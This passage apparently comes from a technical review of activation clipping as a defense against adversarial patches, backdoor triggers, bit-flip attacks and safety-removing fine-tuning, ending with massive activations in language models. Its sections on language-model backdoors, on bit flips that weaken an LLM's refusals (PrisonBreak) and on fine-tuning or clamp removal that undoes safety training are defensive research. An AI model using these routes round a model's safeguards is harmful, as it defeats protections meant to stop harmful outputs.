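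Their defense, feature norm clipping, shortens the long vectors. If v is the vector at one location, ‖v‖ its length and m the average length over all locations in the same image, the defense replaces v with

v × min(1, αm / ‖v‖)

With α = 1, the network shrinks every vector longer than the average to the average length and keeps its direction. It does this after each of its main blocks.

Suppose the last layer has 49 locations. At 39 of them the vectors have length 1 and favor "dog", and at the 10 that the patch affects they have length 4 and favor "toaster". Before clipping, "toaster" wins by 40 to 39. The average length is 79/49, or about 1.6, so clipping vectors to that length cuts the patch's total to about 16, and "dog" wins by 39 to 16.

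Yu and colleagues tested the defense on ImageNet with patches that covered 5% of the picture. They optimized each patch against the network with the clipping already in place. These are their results with α = 1.1:

| Network | Accuracy without patch: original → clipped | Accuracy with patch: original → clipped |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% → 73.3% | 0.3% → 59.6% |
| Inception-V3 | 77.9% → 74.3% | 0.4% → 59.6% |
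| MobileNet-V2 | 71.6% → 65.5% | 4.7% → 49.5% |

This is a far larger effect than any bounded ReLU has shown. The clipping adds about 5% to the computation in ResNet-50 and lowers ordinary accuracy by a few points. It works here because the attacker needs long vectors to get a large effect from a small area. Stretching the patch to four times as wide as it was high spread its influence over more of the picture and lowered accuracy from 58.3% to 55.4% (with α = 1). A patch made for one specific picture lowered accuracy to 50.6%. An attack that slightly changes every pixel doesn't need long vectors, and Yu and colleagues say the pattern they found exists only for localized attacks.

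The method also differs from ordinary range restriction because its bound comes from the image being classified rather than from profiling. It limits the length of a whole vector, which can be abnormal even if every activation in it is normal. With 2,000 channels, raising every activation from 0.4 to 0.8 doubles the vector's length, but a ceiling of 3 on each activation would not clip any of them. The results therefore support limiting unusually large features, but they don't show that clipping each activation to its recorded range would stop a patch.

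Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) followed up on this work in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Against Universal Patch Attacks Through Feature Norm Suppressing*. The published code, jschenthu's *FNS*, tests the newer method on CIFAR-10 with patches that cover 10% of the picture.

### Gradient masking

A defense can also appear to work because it disables the attack used to test it. Where a function is flat, its slope is zero, so a gradient calculated through it gives the attacker no direction to follow. A harmful change to the picture may still exist, and an attacker who finds it another way can use it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call this lack of useful gradients "gradient masking". They found that seven defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, relied on it.

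A clamp's output is constant outside its range, so its gradient there is zero. A loose clamp blocks little of the gradient because ordinary images seldom push activations past its bounds. A tight clamp can zero the gradient for many activations at once, so it may look more robust in a gradient-based test than it is.

The clearest example is a defense that Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) proposed in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, which trains networks to work on the flat parts of their activation functions. One function they used was the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 that is almost level at both ends. The idea has some appeal because, as *And/or trade-off in artificial neurons* (2021) explains, a unit whose output is already close to 0 or 1 needs a larger change in input before its output changes.

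Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, trained such a network themselves. Its accuracy under FGSM was 96.6%, compared with 2.5% for an ordinary network. But the gradient was exactly zero for 97.9% of the images, so FGSM left those images unchanged.

Brendel and Bethge recovered the gradient by making the sigmoids less steep. When a sigmoid receives an input of 40, a computer rounds its output to exactly 1 and its slope to 0. Dividing the input by 10 gives nearly the same output, 0.98, but the slope is now about 0.018, which is large enough to use. They calculated gradients on the softened network and tested the resulting pictures on the unsoftened one, whose accuracy fell from 96.6% to 1.7%. They could not check the original networks because they did not have the source code.

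For a clamp, the attacker has an even simpler remedy, which is to run the network with the clamp in place but calculate the gradient as if the clamp had a slope of 1 everywhere. This is a case of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which replaces a step that lacks a useful gradient with a smooth one, but only when calculating gradients.

### An activation defense under adaptive attack

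*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) uses an activation function designed to disrupt the gradient. It keeps the k largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero, much as ASH does when it detects unfamiliar inputs. Suppose k is 2 and a layer produces 5.00, 3.01 and 3.00. The next layer receives 5.00, 3.01 and 0. If a tiny change to the picture raises the last value to 3.02, the next layer receives 5.00, 0 and 3.02 instead. Such jumps occur throughout the network, so a gradient calculated for one picture is wrong for a nearly identical one.

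Xiao and colleagues thought this would also defeat BPDA, since they knew of no smooth function that could stand in for their activation function in every layer. They tested the defense with several white-box attacks and with adversarial examples made on other networks. In every comparison, it was more robust than ReLU under the strongest attack.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then designed an attack for this defense. They began with a standard iterative attack of 400 steps, ten times as many as in the longest original test. It found some adversarial examples, apparently by chance, but did not reliably raise the loss. They plotted the loss around a picture and found that it was level over tiny distances, with jumps in between. The gradient therefore described only the small level area around the starting point.

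They therefore averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the picture at each of 100 steps, which smoothed out the jumps and kept the overall direction. The table compares accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the original attacks and under this one. ε was about 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, and k was a tenth of each layer.

| Network | No attack | Strongest original attack | Averaged gradient |
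|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% | not tested |
| k-winners-take-all | 89.3% | 13.1% | 0% |
| ReLU, adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.6% | not tested |
| k-winners-take-all, adversarial training | 78.9% | 50.7% | 0.16% |

Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the defense made adversarial training worse. Adversarial training can only teach a network to resist the examples its attack finds. When the activation function interferes with that attack, the network trains on weak examples and learns little from them.

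The original tests had also left out attacks that need no gradient. Some of these attacks query the network and observe how its scores or labels change. Adversarial examples made on another network are a poor substitute for such queries, because two networks with the same design can still differ greatly internally. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) likewise notes that Xiao and colleagues did not consider an attacker who could query the network and had its training data.

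Tramèr and colleagues bypassed all 13 defenses they examined, including k-winners-take-all. The defenses all came from leading conferences, and nearly all had already been tested with some form of adaptive attack. No single attack worked on all of them, so an adaptive test has to be designed for the particular defense.

One of the other attacks shows how an attacker could get past a range check. The defense it targeted flagged a picture as adversarial if adding random noise changed its logits in an unusual way, and its developers claimed to detect 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues altered the input until its logits matched those of an ordinary picture from another class. This fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught 17% of the attacks, or 10% in a version that used more kinds of noise. After they also made the attack hold up under noise, the detector caught none.

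The same approach can target the activations of an inner layer. If an altered picture produces nearly the same activations as an ordinary picture of a cat, any clipping range that contains the cat picture's activations will also contain the altered picture's, apart from small differences, so clipping will barely change them.

### Clipping and adversarial training compared

Few clipping defenses have been tested this way. A standard attack defeated bounded ReLU, so a specially designed one was unnecessary. Kurakin and colleagues tested ReLU6 with white-box attacks of at most 20 steps, so a longer attack might still remove its small gains. The main tests of Ranger and ReAct did not involve an attacker.

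Feature norm clipping has the best evidence, because Yu and colleagues calculated their attack's gradients through the clipping step. Their analysis also shows that clipping weakens the gradient at the patch's location, so testing with an attack that doesn't use gradients would help show how much of the remaining accuracy depends on that effect.

*JumpReLU* (Erichson, Yao and Mahoney, 2019) does the opposite of imposing an upper bound. It sets small positive activations to zero and leaves large ones unchanged, which aims to remove the faint signals an attacker adds. The paper also reports that bounded ReLU performed poorly in preliminary tests. Without adversarial training, JumpReLU raised the accuracy of a large CIFAR-10 network under a seven-step white-box attack only from 0.37% to 0.95%. With adversarial training, it raised accuracy from 60.43% to 67.89%, but running the attack for more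 steps weakened the protection.

In the tests by Xiao and colleagues, adversarial training was far more effective than their activation function against attacks that change the whole picture. It raised the accuracy of an ordinary ReLU network under these attacks from 0% to 43.6%, and a variant called TRADES raised it to 49.8%. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 92.9% to 83.5% with adversarial training and to 79.7% with TRADES, a much larger drop than a loose clamp would cause. The training also takes a lot of computation, because it has to generate new adversarial examples throughout.

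Adversarial training can also fail if the attack used in training is weak. Kurakin and colleagues trained a network on one-step adversarial examples. At ε = 16, it correctly classified 73.9% of one-step adversarial images but only 1.5% of those from an iterative attack of the same size. At ε = 2, the training raised accuracy under the iterative attack from 23.3% to 29.1%, a smaller gain than the 9.6 points from ReLU6.

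Yu and colleagues found that clipping defended better against patches than an adversarial training method that trains the network on pictures with simulated patches. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 28.1% with no defense, 46.9% with adversarial training and 54.7% with clipping. Using both raised accuracy under attack to 68.0% but lowered accuracy without a patch from 94.1% to 91.9%.

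## Backdoor triggers and deliberate changes to a model's weights

Some attackers change the model instead of searching for inputs that fool it. An attacker usually plants a backdoor in an image classifier by adding a small mark, the trigger, to some training pictures and labeling those pictures as one target class. The trained network still passes tests on ordinary pictures, but it assigns almost any picture that contains the trigger to the target class. The attack success rate is the share of pictures with the trigger that the network assigns to the target class.

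### Why a trigger produces large activations

Pictures of birds differ in species, pose and lighting, so a network has to combine many clues to recognize a bird. A typical backdoor trigger, however, looks the same in every poisoned picture. *MM-BD* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) argues that training overfits to this repeated pattern and that the units that respond to it become abnormally active. The trigger also has to outweigh the rest of the picture, which still shows its original subject, such as a cat.

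They illustrate this with a linear model. Suppose that after training, the labeled class outscores every other class by at least 5 on each training picture. On a clean picture of a cat, "cat" outscores "truck" by at least 5. On the same picture with a trigger for "truck", "truck" must outscore "cat" by at least 5. The trigger must therefore shift the difference between the two scores by at least 10, twice the minimum margin.

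The experiments found a similar pattern in real networks, which aren't linear. The MM-BD detector starts from random images and adjusts their pixels to maximize one class's lead over the others. It repeats this for every class and flags the network if one class's maximum lead is far larger than the other classes' leads. It needs no clean images and no guess about the trigger's appearance. On CIFAR-10, it detected between 76.7% and 100% of the backdoored networks, depending on the trigger, and wrongly flagged 13.3% of the clean ones.

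The linear argument gives the size of the score shift a trigger must cause, but that shift could come from a few large activations, which clipping can limit, or from many small changes.

### Learning the bounds from clean pictures

A defender can record a backdoored network's activation ranges on clean images. These images don't contain the trigger, so the large activations it causes aren't recorded. But some units respond to both the trigger and ordinary features, which makes it hard to find a bound that blocks the response to the trigger and preserves the response to ordinary features.

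*UNIT* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024) tested bounds set the same number of standard deviations above each unit's mean against a backdoor that is hard to remove. At 3.5 standard deviations, accuracy was 90%, but the attack still worked 20% of the time. At 1.5, the attack success rate fell to 4%, but accuracy fell to 40%. Training a separate bound for each unit instead gave an attack success rate of 4.0% and accuracy of 91.6%.

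The *MM-BD* paper also introduces a clipping method, MM-BM, which learns its bounds by minimizing

average of (clipped logit − original logit)² + λ × (size of the bounds)

The average covers every class and a small set of clean pictures. The method adjusts λ automatically so that the clipped network classifies at least 95% of these pictures correctly. FitAct uses a similar penalty against hardware faults, but its first term compares the network's outputs with the correct labels. MM-BM uses the original logits because a backdoor should hardly affect them on clean pictures. This also gives each picture a target for every class instead of a single label. Twenty pictures per class were enough to cut the success rate of a small patch trigger from 99.9% to 1.8%, while accuracy fell from 91.6% to 90.6%.

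MM-BM failed against a trigger that adds a faint chessboard pattern across the whole picture. The attack success rate was 99.9% before clipping and 99.5% after. This trigger raises activations only slightly above their clean levels, so an upper bound removes little.

The same team tried to fix this with MMAC (maximum-margin activation clipping). Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection*, keep the first term but replace the penalty on the bounds:

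average of (clipped logit − original logit)² + λ × (average of the largest leads found for each class)

The search for the largest leads uses the clipped network, so a lower bound helps only if it reduces the lead one class can have over the others. *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers* (2023) explains that abnormally large leads can occur in more than one part of the input space, so each class needs several searches from different starting images. MMAC repeats these searches as the bounds change, so it takes about 274 seconds per network, compared with 25 for MM-BM.

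MMDF, an extension of MMAC, runs the original and clipped networks side by side and measures how much clipping shrinks the lead of the class the original network chose. For example, the lead might fall from 8 to 7.5 for a clean picture and from 20 to −2 for a triggered one. MMDF flags a picture if fewer than 0.5% of clean pictures should show a drop that large. The system can then refuse to answer or use the clipped network's best alternative. All other pictures keep their original labels, much as in the version of ReAct that computes the logits twice.

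Wang and colleagues compared the three methods on CIFAR-10:

| Trigger | Attack success, no defense | MM-BM | MMAC | MMDF | Clean accuracy: no defense → MMAC / MMDF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessboard | 99.26% | 81.77% | 26.19% | 0.45% | 91.26% → 87.92% / 89.12% |
| Small patch | 99.41% | 1.49% | 2.21% | 0.09% | 91.63% → 88.42% / 89.42% |
| Faint patch | 95.08% | 3.45% | 4.00% | 1.24% | 91.57% → 88.23% / 90.04% |
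| Slight warping of the picture | 96.25% | 9.85% | 4.24% | 2.66% | 90.94% → 88.00% / 87.02% |
| Different trigger for each picture | 94.26% | 1.57% | 1.70% | 3.37% | 90.65% → 88.98% / 89.22% |
| Trigger planted without false labels | 94.13% | 1.79% | 1.74% | 0.01% | 88.68% → 86.21% / 86.79% |

MMAC improves on MM-BM mainly against the chessboard trigger, and even there the results varied widely between networks. When a defense blocks the attacker's target label, the model can still give another wrong label. With the chessboard trigger, MMAC labeled 52% of the triggered pictures correctly and MMDF 67%, compared with 84% and 86% for the small patch.

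These bounds are much tighter than Ranger's, and they reduce accuracy more. On a network with no backdoor, accuracy fell from 91.41% to 87.47% with MMAC and 88.99% with MMDF. A defender who doesn't know whether a network has a backdoor has to accept this loss to guard against one.

### Lower bounds, transformers and text

ReLU needs only an upper bound, but LeakyReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small factor (0.1 here), so its outputs have no limit in either direction. When Wang and colleagues planted a patch backdoor in a network with LeakyReLU, the trigger produced unusually large negative activations as well as positive ones, so they trained both a lower and an upper bound. MMAC reduced the attack success rate from 99.98% to 4.77% and accuracy from 91.96% to 87.16%, while MMDF reduced them to 0.01% and 90.07%. An upper bound alone would have left the large negative activations in place,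 and the same problem could arise in a transformer, whose residual stream also contains negative values.

Cheng and colleagues tested UNIT on a wider range of backdoors. Across 14 attacks on CIFAR-10, their learned bounds reduced the average attack success rate from 98.39% to 3.20% and accuracy from 94.26% to 91.77%. The most resistant backdoor still worked on 15% of triggered pictures. Applying the method to the attention layers of a vision transformer with a patch backdoor reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 5.78% and lowered accuracy by 3.23 percentage points.

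UNIT used 5% of the clean training data, which a defender may not have. *PAD-FT* (2024) learns the same kind of upper bounds from a subset that it first filters itself. The filtering has to work well, since a triggered picture left in the subset could raise the bounds to the activations they are meant to block.

*BadActs* (2024) applies a related defense to backdoored language models, moving abnormal activations back toward narrow intervals learned from clean text. Because it works on activations, it can counter triggers that consist of particular words as well as triggers based on more abstract features of the text, which a filter that deletes suspicious words could miss.

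### Triggers that keep activations ordinary

An attacker who controls training can discourage the large activations that these defenses look for. Wang and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew their method and had the defender's clean images. This attacker trained the network with an extra penalty whenever the trigger pushed an activation above the expected bounds.

With a mild penalty, the network's accuracy was 90.03% without a defense, and MMAC limited the attack success rate to 2.48%. With the strongest penalty, the attack succeeded 53.08% of the time despite MMAC, but the network's accuracy dropped to 77.77%. Wang and colleagues argue that such low accuracy would reveal the attack.

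A penalty between these extremes is more worrying because it lowered accuracy only to 88.68% while raising the attack success rate under MMAC to 15.76%. That rate may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. Under MMDF, the attack success rate was at most 5.57% at every setting.

The attacker in this test used only the small patch, which normally produces large activations. The chessboard pattern largely defeated MM-BM even without the penalty, and Wang and colleagues did not report a test that combined the pattern with the penalty. Their results are therefore good evidence that MM-BM works against one adaptive attack, but weaker evidence that it would work against an adaptive attack whose trigger is already faint and spread out.

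In the *MM-BD* experiments, an attacker trained networks to shrink the target class's abnormal lead. The detector missed the most heavily adjusted networks, but MM-BM's activation bounds still cut the average attack success rate to 2.3%. Shrinking the lead apparently left enough large internal activations for clipping to work.

Backdoors in language models may work without unusual activations. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) analyzes models that their developers deliberately trained with harmless triggers. It warns that defenses based on abnormal activations can miss a backdoor planted during pretraining if the backdoor uses the model's normal components. For example, a trigger that made a model switch to French could produce much the same activations as an ordinary request for French, in which case clipping would have nothing abnormal to remove.

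### Bit flips chosen by an attacker

Attackers can also change weights while a model is running. In a technique called Rowhammer, a program rapidly and repeatedly accesses some rows of a memory chip until bits in neighboring rows flip. Unlike with random faults, the attacker may be able to choose which bits flip.

In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) counted a weight as vulnerable if flipping one of its bits could reduce the network's accuracy by more than a tenth of its original value. In 18 of the 19 image classifiers they studied, between 40% and 51% of the weights were vulnerable. The figure was 99% in the remaining network, which used an activation function that passes on negative values.

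They then limited the size of the activations without retraining. For the large networks, they estimated the share of vulnerable weights from samples of 20,000:

| Network | Limit on activations | Vulnerable weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | None (ReLU) | 47.34% | 56.52% |
| AlexNet | 6 in every layer | 2.8% | 39.80% |
| AlexNet | Each layer's recorded maximum | 5.32% | 56.52% |
| VGG16 | None (ReLU) | 41.13% | 64.28% |
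| VGG16 | 6 in every layer | 11.67% | 38.58% |
| VGG16 | Each layer's recorded maximum | 12.14% | 64.28% |

A limit of 6 ruined the accuracy of both networks, while using the recorded maximum as the limit gave nearly as much protection without reducing accuracy. In a small network for handwritten digits, training from the start with ReLU6 reduced the vulnerable share from 50.2% to 1.4%, and training with tanh reduced it to 2.3%.

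These figures suggest that clipping helps much more against random faults than against attacks. Suppose that in each vulnerable weight of VGG16, only the top exponent bit is dangerous. Clipping then lowers the chance that one random flip does serious damage from about 1.3% to 0.4%. But VGG16 has 138 million weights, so nearly 17 million vulnerable ones remain, and an attacker who can flip any bit needs only one of them. In practice, Rowhammer works only on weak memory cells, so having fewer vulnerable weights should make some attacks harder. Hong and colleagues conclude that limiting activations lowers the attacker's chance of success but does not prevent the damage.

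Storing weights as integers seems to offer stronger protection. Hong and colleagues found no vulnerable weights in a small network that used 8-bit integers. But quantized networks usually keep a small share of their stored values at higher precision, and Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues found in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) that flips in those values do far more damage. The 8-bit values held between 90.3% and 99.8% of the parameter bits in six image networks, so a random flip nearly always hit one of them and did little harm, but an attacker can target the higher-precision values instead.

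Adding Ranger's clamps to these six networks did not change the attack's success rate. In 91% of the activation layers, Ranger's bounds were the same as the integer format's own limits. A damaging flip could push a whole channel to its limit on every input, and a clamp does not change a value at the limit. Setting out-of-range values to zero would not help here either, because a value at the limit is still within the range.

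Abumandour and colleagues also tried stricter bounds, using a separate range for each channel and clamping after more operations. The attack's success rate on ResNet50 fell from 89.8% to 66.5%, but it stayed at 96.8% or higher on the other five networks.

Coalson, Woo and colleagues found in *PrisonBreak* (2024) that targeted bit flips can also weaken a language model's trained refusals. They tested range restriction as a defense on three models, clamping the output of each transformer block to bounds recorded on ordinary instructions. The average attack success rate was 87.21% both with and without the clamps. They suggest that the models' normal activations include such large values that the recorded bounds were too high to have an effect. They did not test tighter bounds or separate bounds for each unit, which might work better.

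Limiting the weights worked better until the attacker adapted. When Coalson and colleagues reset each layer's weights to their original range before every answer, the average attack success rate dropped to 9.64%. It rose to 70.23% when the attacker chose bit flips that kept the weights inside that range. Attackers would adapt in a similar way to a clamp on activations if its bounds were tight enough to stop the original attack.

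### Fine-tuning that removes safety training

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples. Developers use it to teach a language model to refuse harmful requests, and someone else with the weights can use it to undo that training. Unlike a bit flip, which can make one weight enormous, fine-tuning usually changes many weights slightly.

A model can therefore behave very differently while its activations stay in their recorded ranges. Suppose an activation has a recorded range of 0 to 4 and rises to 2 when a request is harmful. The model multiplies it by a weight of 0.5 and adds the result, 1, to a score for refusing. If fine-tuning changes the weight to −0.5, the same activation subtracts 1 from the score, and the model may now comply. Clipping doesn't prevent this because the activation is still 2, which is within its range.

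Range restriction limits the size of each activation, but the model's behavior depends on how activations combine. A model needs the same grammar and factual knowledge to answer harmful and harmless requests, so there is no obvious reason for a harmful answer to need larger activations.

None of the experiments described here tested range restriction on a language model fine-tuned to remove its refusals. The closest evidence comes from Coalson and colleagues, who examined a model edited to suppress its refusals. In its last layer, most activations for harmful requests lay close to those for harmless ones and resembled the original model's activations for harmless requests. A range recorded on harmless text would probably contain most of them. But the comparison compressed thousands of activations into two dimensions, which could have hidden a few values outside the range.

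### Who controls the clamp

A clamp is a step in the program that runs the model, not part of the weights, so anyone who downloads the weights and runs them on their own computer can delete the clamp or raise its bounds. If the original bounds were loose, either change has almost no effect on ordinary answers, because the clamp rarely changed any activations.

A developer could try to make the clamp harder to remove by training the model with tight bounds, so that it works badly without them. But anyone with the weights could leave the clamp in place and fine-tune the model to work around it, or remove the clamp and repair the damage with further training. None of the studies covered here measured how much work either approach would take, so there is little basis for treating a clamp as protection for openly released weights.

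Backdoors are a more favorable case for clipping because the person running the model is the intended victim. A company that downloads a suspicious classifier has no reason to remove the bounds. The attacker has to plan for them during training and cannot turn them off later.

Users of a hosted model can only send requests and receive answers, because the operator keeps the weights and runs the code. They can search for a prompt that works despite the clamp, but they cannot remove the clamp. An intruder who gains control of the operator's software could change both the clamp and the weights. Someone who can only flip bits in memory might succeed without changing the clamp, as in the tests by Coalson and colleagues.

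Some operators also let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own examples. The operator can keep the clamp on during and after this training, and can compare the tuned model's activations with the original's. But the customer's examples may still teach the model to comply with harmful requests using activations inside the permitted range. These experiments don't show whether any bounds could prevent this without also blocking useful fine-tuning.

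## Large activations in language models and the cost of clipping them

Ranger's clamps protected image networks without lowering their accuracy because a bound above every ordinary activation was still low enough to catch most harmful faults. Most language models have no such bound because, on every input, they depend on a few activations that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest. A clamp loose enough to leave those activations unchanged also lets very large errors through, which is probably why clamping did nothing against the bit flips that Coalson and colleagues used to weaken refusals. A much tighter clamp could leave the model unable to write sensible text.

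### Outlier features and massive activations

These large values became a practical problem when researchers tried to store activations as 8-bit integers, because one huge activation makes the steps between stored values too coarse for the rest. In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) found that the simplest way of doing this raised the perplexity of a 13-billion-parameter model from 12.45 to 19.08. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 12 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 12 equally likely tokens.

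They traced the problem to outlier features. A feature here is one coordinate of the residual stream, and it is an outlier if its magnitude reaches 6 in at least a quarter of the layers and at 6% or more of the token positions. A model with 6.7 billion parameters produced about 150,000 outlier values per sequence, concentrated in six coordinates. Storing the outlier coordinates in 16 bits and the rest in 8 bits brought the larger model's perplexity back to 12.45.

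Massive activations are rarer and far larger than outlier features. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines them as activations with a magnitude above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. For a short text, a middle layer of Meta's LLaMA2-7B produced about 40,000 activations with a median magnitude of 0.2. The four largest were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477. The massive activations always occurred in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first period or line break. Neither coordinate was an outlier feature by Dettmers and colleagues' definition.

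Peak activations vary widely among newer models. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, ran the same 5,000 texts through 24 models and found massive activations in 20 of them. The highest peak was 696,320, in Google's Gemma3-27B. The 16-bit format in the earlier bit-flip example cannot store values above 65,504. Some models in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family peaked at only 120 to 130. Model size was a poor predictor of the peak across families, so an engineer has to profile each model and cannot reuse bounds from a similar one.

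### What the large values do for attention

An attention head scores the current token against itself and each earlier token, then converts the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1. It must therefore put its attention somewhere, even when no token is useful. Many heads put most of it on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how massive activations help to create these sinks:

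1. One or two early layers add huge values to a few coordinates of the residual stream, mainly at the first token.
2. The values stay there through the middle of the network, because each later layer adds only a hundredth or a thousandth as much to those coordinates.
3. Before each attention or MLP layer, the model normalizes the stream, which shrinks the huge values to a moderate size and nearly erases the token's other coordinates.
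4. The token then looks almost the same whatever the text, so heads can use it as a fixed place to put spare attention.
5. Near the end, one or a few layers add equally large values of the opposite sign, which cancel the first ones.

The normalization in step 3 is usually RMSNorm. For a vector h with d coordinates and length ‖h‖, it computes

h × √d / ‖h‖

Suppose h has 4,096 coordinates. Two of them are 2,500 and −1,500, and the rest have a magnitude of 0.2. The length is about 2,915, so normalization turns the two large values into 55 and −33 and the others into about 0.004. If a clamp first limits every coordinate to between −10 and 10, the length falls to about 19, and normalization gives 34, −34 and 0.67. The clamp changes only two coordinates, but the other 4,094 reach the next layer about 150 times larger than they would without it.

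Clamping could also break the cancellation in step 5. If the clamp cuts a coordinate to 10 and a late layer still subtracts 2,500 from it, the coordinate ends up at −2,490 just before the model outputs its next token.

A clamp can also prevent massive activations without being applied to them directly. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that in six models, a single coordinate of the input to one MLP layer controls whether massive activations appear. They appear only when that coordinate is large enough or, in some models, small enough. Clamping that coordinate to too narrow a range would therefore prevent them.

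### Setting large values to zero or to their average

Dettmers and colleagues set the outlier features, about 0.1% of all features, to zero and found that perplexity rose by 600% to 1,000%. Zeroing an equal number of random features raised it by about 0.1%.

Sun, Chen and colleagues needed to change even less. They altered only the massive activations in the layer where these first appear, which meant at most four numbers in LLaMA2-7B and two in LLaMA2-13B. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text and average accuracy on five sets of questions.

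| Change | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing the same number of typical activations did no harm. The averages came from 100 other texts, so the massive activations evidently carry almost no information about the text being processed. They work like constants that the model has to store.

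Zeroing out-of-range activations protected VGG-16 far better than clamping them. In these language models, however, zeroing with too low a bound would remove the large constant activations and break the model on every input. Clamping might do less damage, but these experiments did not test it.

The models in these experiments date from 2023 or earlier. *LongAct* (2026) tested a newer model, Qwen3-8B, by altering the queries and keys it uses to calculate attention scores. Replacing the largest 30% of these activations with the overall average made the model collapse on long documents, but replacing the smallest 30% left its answers coherent. Averages failed here because every altered activation received the same value, whereas Sun, Chen and colleagues replaced each massive activation with its own average.

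Researchers still disagree about whether massive activations are necessary. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that in two small models with a separate, protected channel for their answers, massive activations formed again inside that channel, even though it might have made them unnecessary. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) found that as massive activations grow during training, models become more robust to small changes to their token vectors. Suppressing massive activations might therefore weaken robustness, although both trends could have a common cause.

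*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), however, reports better results on several tasks after loosening the rigid pattern that massive activations impose on a token. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters that had much smaller peaks and predicted text equally well. Adding a normalization step after each layer lowered the peak from 3,818 to 520, while perplexity went from 10.1 to 9.8. One explanation that would reconcile the evidence is that a model can learn a substitute for massive activations during training but not afterward.

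### Why one bound per layer fails

The LLaMA2-7B figures show how hard it is to choose a single bound. This table shows the results of applying different magnitude limits to the roughly 40,000 activations in that layer.

| Limit | Activations changed | Largest activation after clamping |
|---|---|---|
| 2,622 | 0 | 2,622 |
| 45.7 | 9 | 45.7 |
| 10.6 | 99 | 10.6 |
| 1.1 | about 400 | 1.1 |

If the limit is set at the recorded maximum, a fault can turn an ordinary activation of 0.2 into 2,600, more than 10,000 times its proper value, and the clamp will not correct it. A limit of 45.7 still allows an error more than 200 times the size of a typical activation. It leaves 99.98% of activations unchanged but cuts the largest one by 98%. Percentile bounds are therefore dangerous here. Even a bound at the 99.9th percentile would cut every massive activation to a small fraction of its size.

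Giving each coordinate its own range solves most of the problem. Only two of LLaMA2-7B's 4,096 coordinates need bounds wide enough for massive activations, and the others can have tight bounds. Storing an upper and a lower bound for every coordinate after each of the 32 layers takes about 262,000 numbers, which is negligible compared with the model's 7 billion weights.

The two exceptional coordinates would still have very loose bounds at every token, although only one or two tokens need them. Separate ranges for the first token would help, but LLaMA2-7B also has massive activations at the first period or line break, which can occur anywhere, so the clamp would need a rule for recognizing those tokens. Mixtral-8x7B also has massive activations at common words such as "and" and "of".

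A range around the usual value makes more sense for massive activations than a ceiling. The largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 across texts, with a standard deviation of 141. A ceiling would miss a fault that turned this value into 0.5, although Sun, Chen and colleagues showed that losing these values ruins the model's performance. A range of three standard deviations on either side of the mean, from 2,134 to 2,980, would catch the fault.

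The recorded maximum also depends on the sample and the model version. When Chen, Tian and colleagues repeated their measurements on subsets of 1,000 texts, the standard deviation of the maximum was up to about 10% of its mean. In the Ling-mini models, the maximum rose from 7,648 to 10,240 between 5 trillion and 20 trillion training tokens. Training Qwen2.5-32B to follow instructions lowered its maximum from 30,848 to 22,144. Engineers should therefore record the bounds again after any further training.

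### Limits that developers build in

Several developers train language models with limits on some of their internal values. Google's Gemma 2 uses soft-capping, which replaces a value x with

cap × tanh(x / cap)

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024) caps attention scores at 50 and final logits at 30, using the formula cap × tanh(value / cap). With a cap of 30, a logit of 10 becomes 9.6 and a logit of 60 becomes 28.9. Unlike a clamp, the formula changes every value except 0, but it keeps the values in order. Google DeepMind gives no reason for the cap in its description of the architecture.

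Gemma 2's final cap appears to matter in ordinary use. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) tests how well a linear approximation predicts the largest effect that changing a model's internal state can have on its output. The typical error was 28% for Gemma 2 and between 2.1% and 5.6% for models without a cap, and removing the cap eliminated most of the difference. A Ranger-style clamp, by contrast, should rarely affect how a model processes normal inputs.

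Soft-capping in Gemma 2 applies only to attention scores and logits, so it did not keep the residual stream small. Chen, Tian and colleagues measured a peak of 157,696 in the 27-billion-parameter version. Google later replaced soft-capping with a method that normalizes the queries and keys before comparing them (*Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025).

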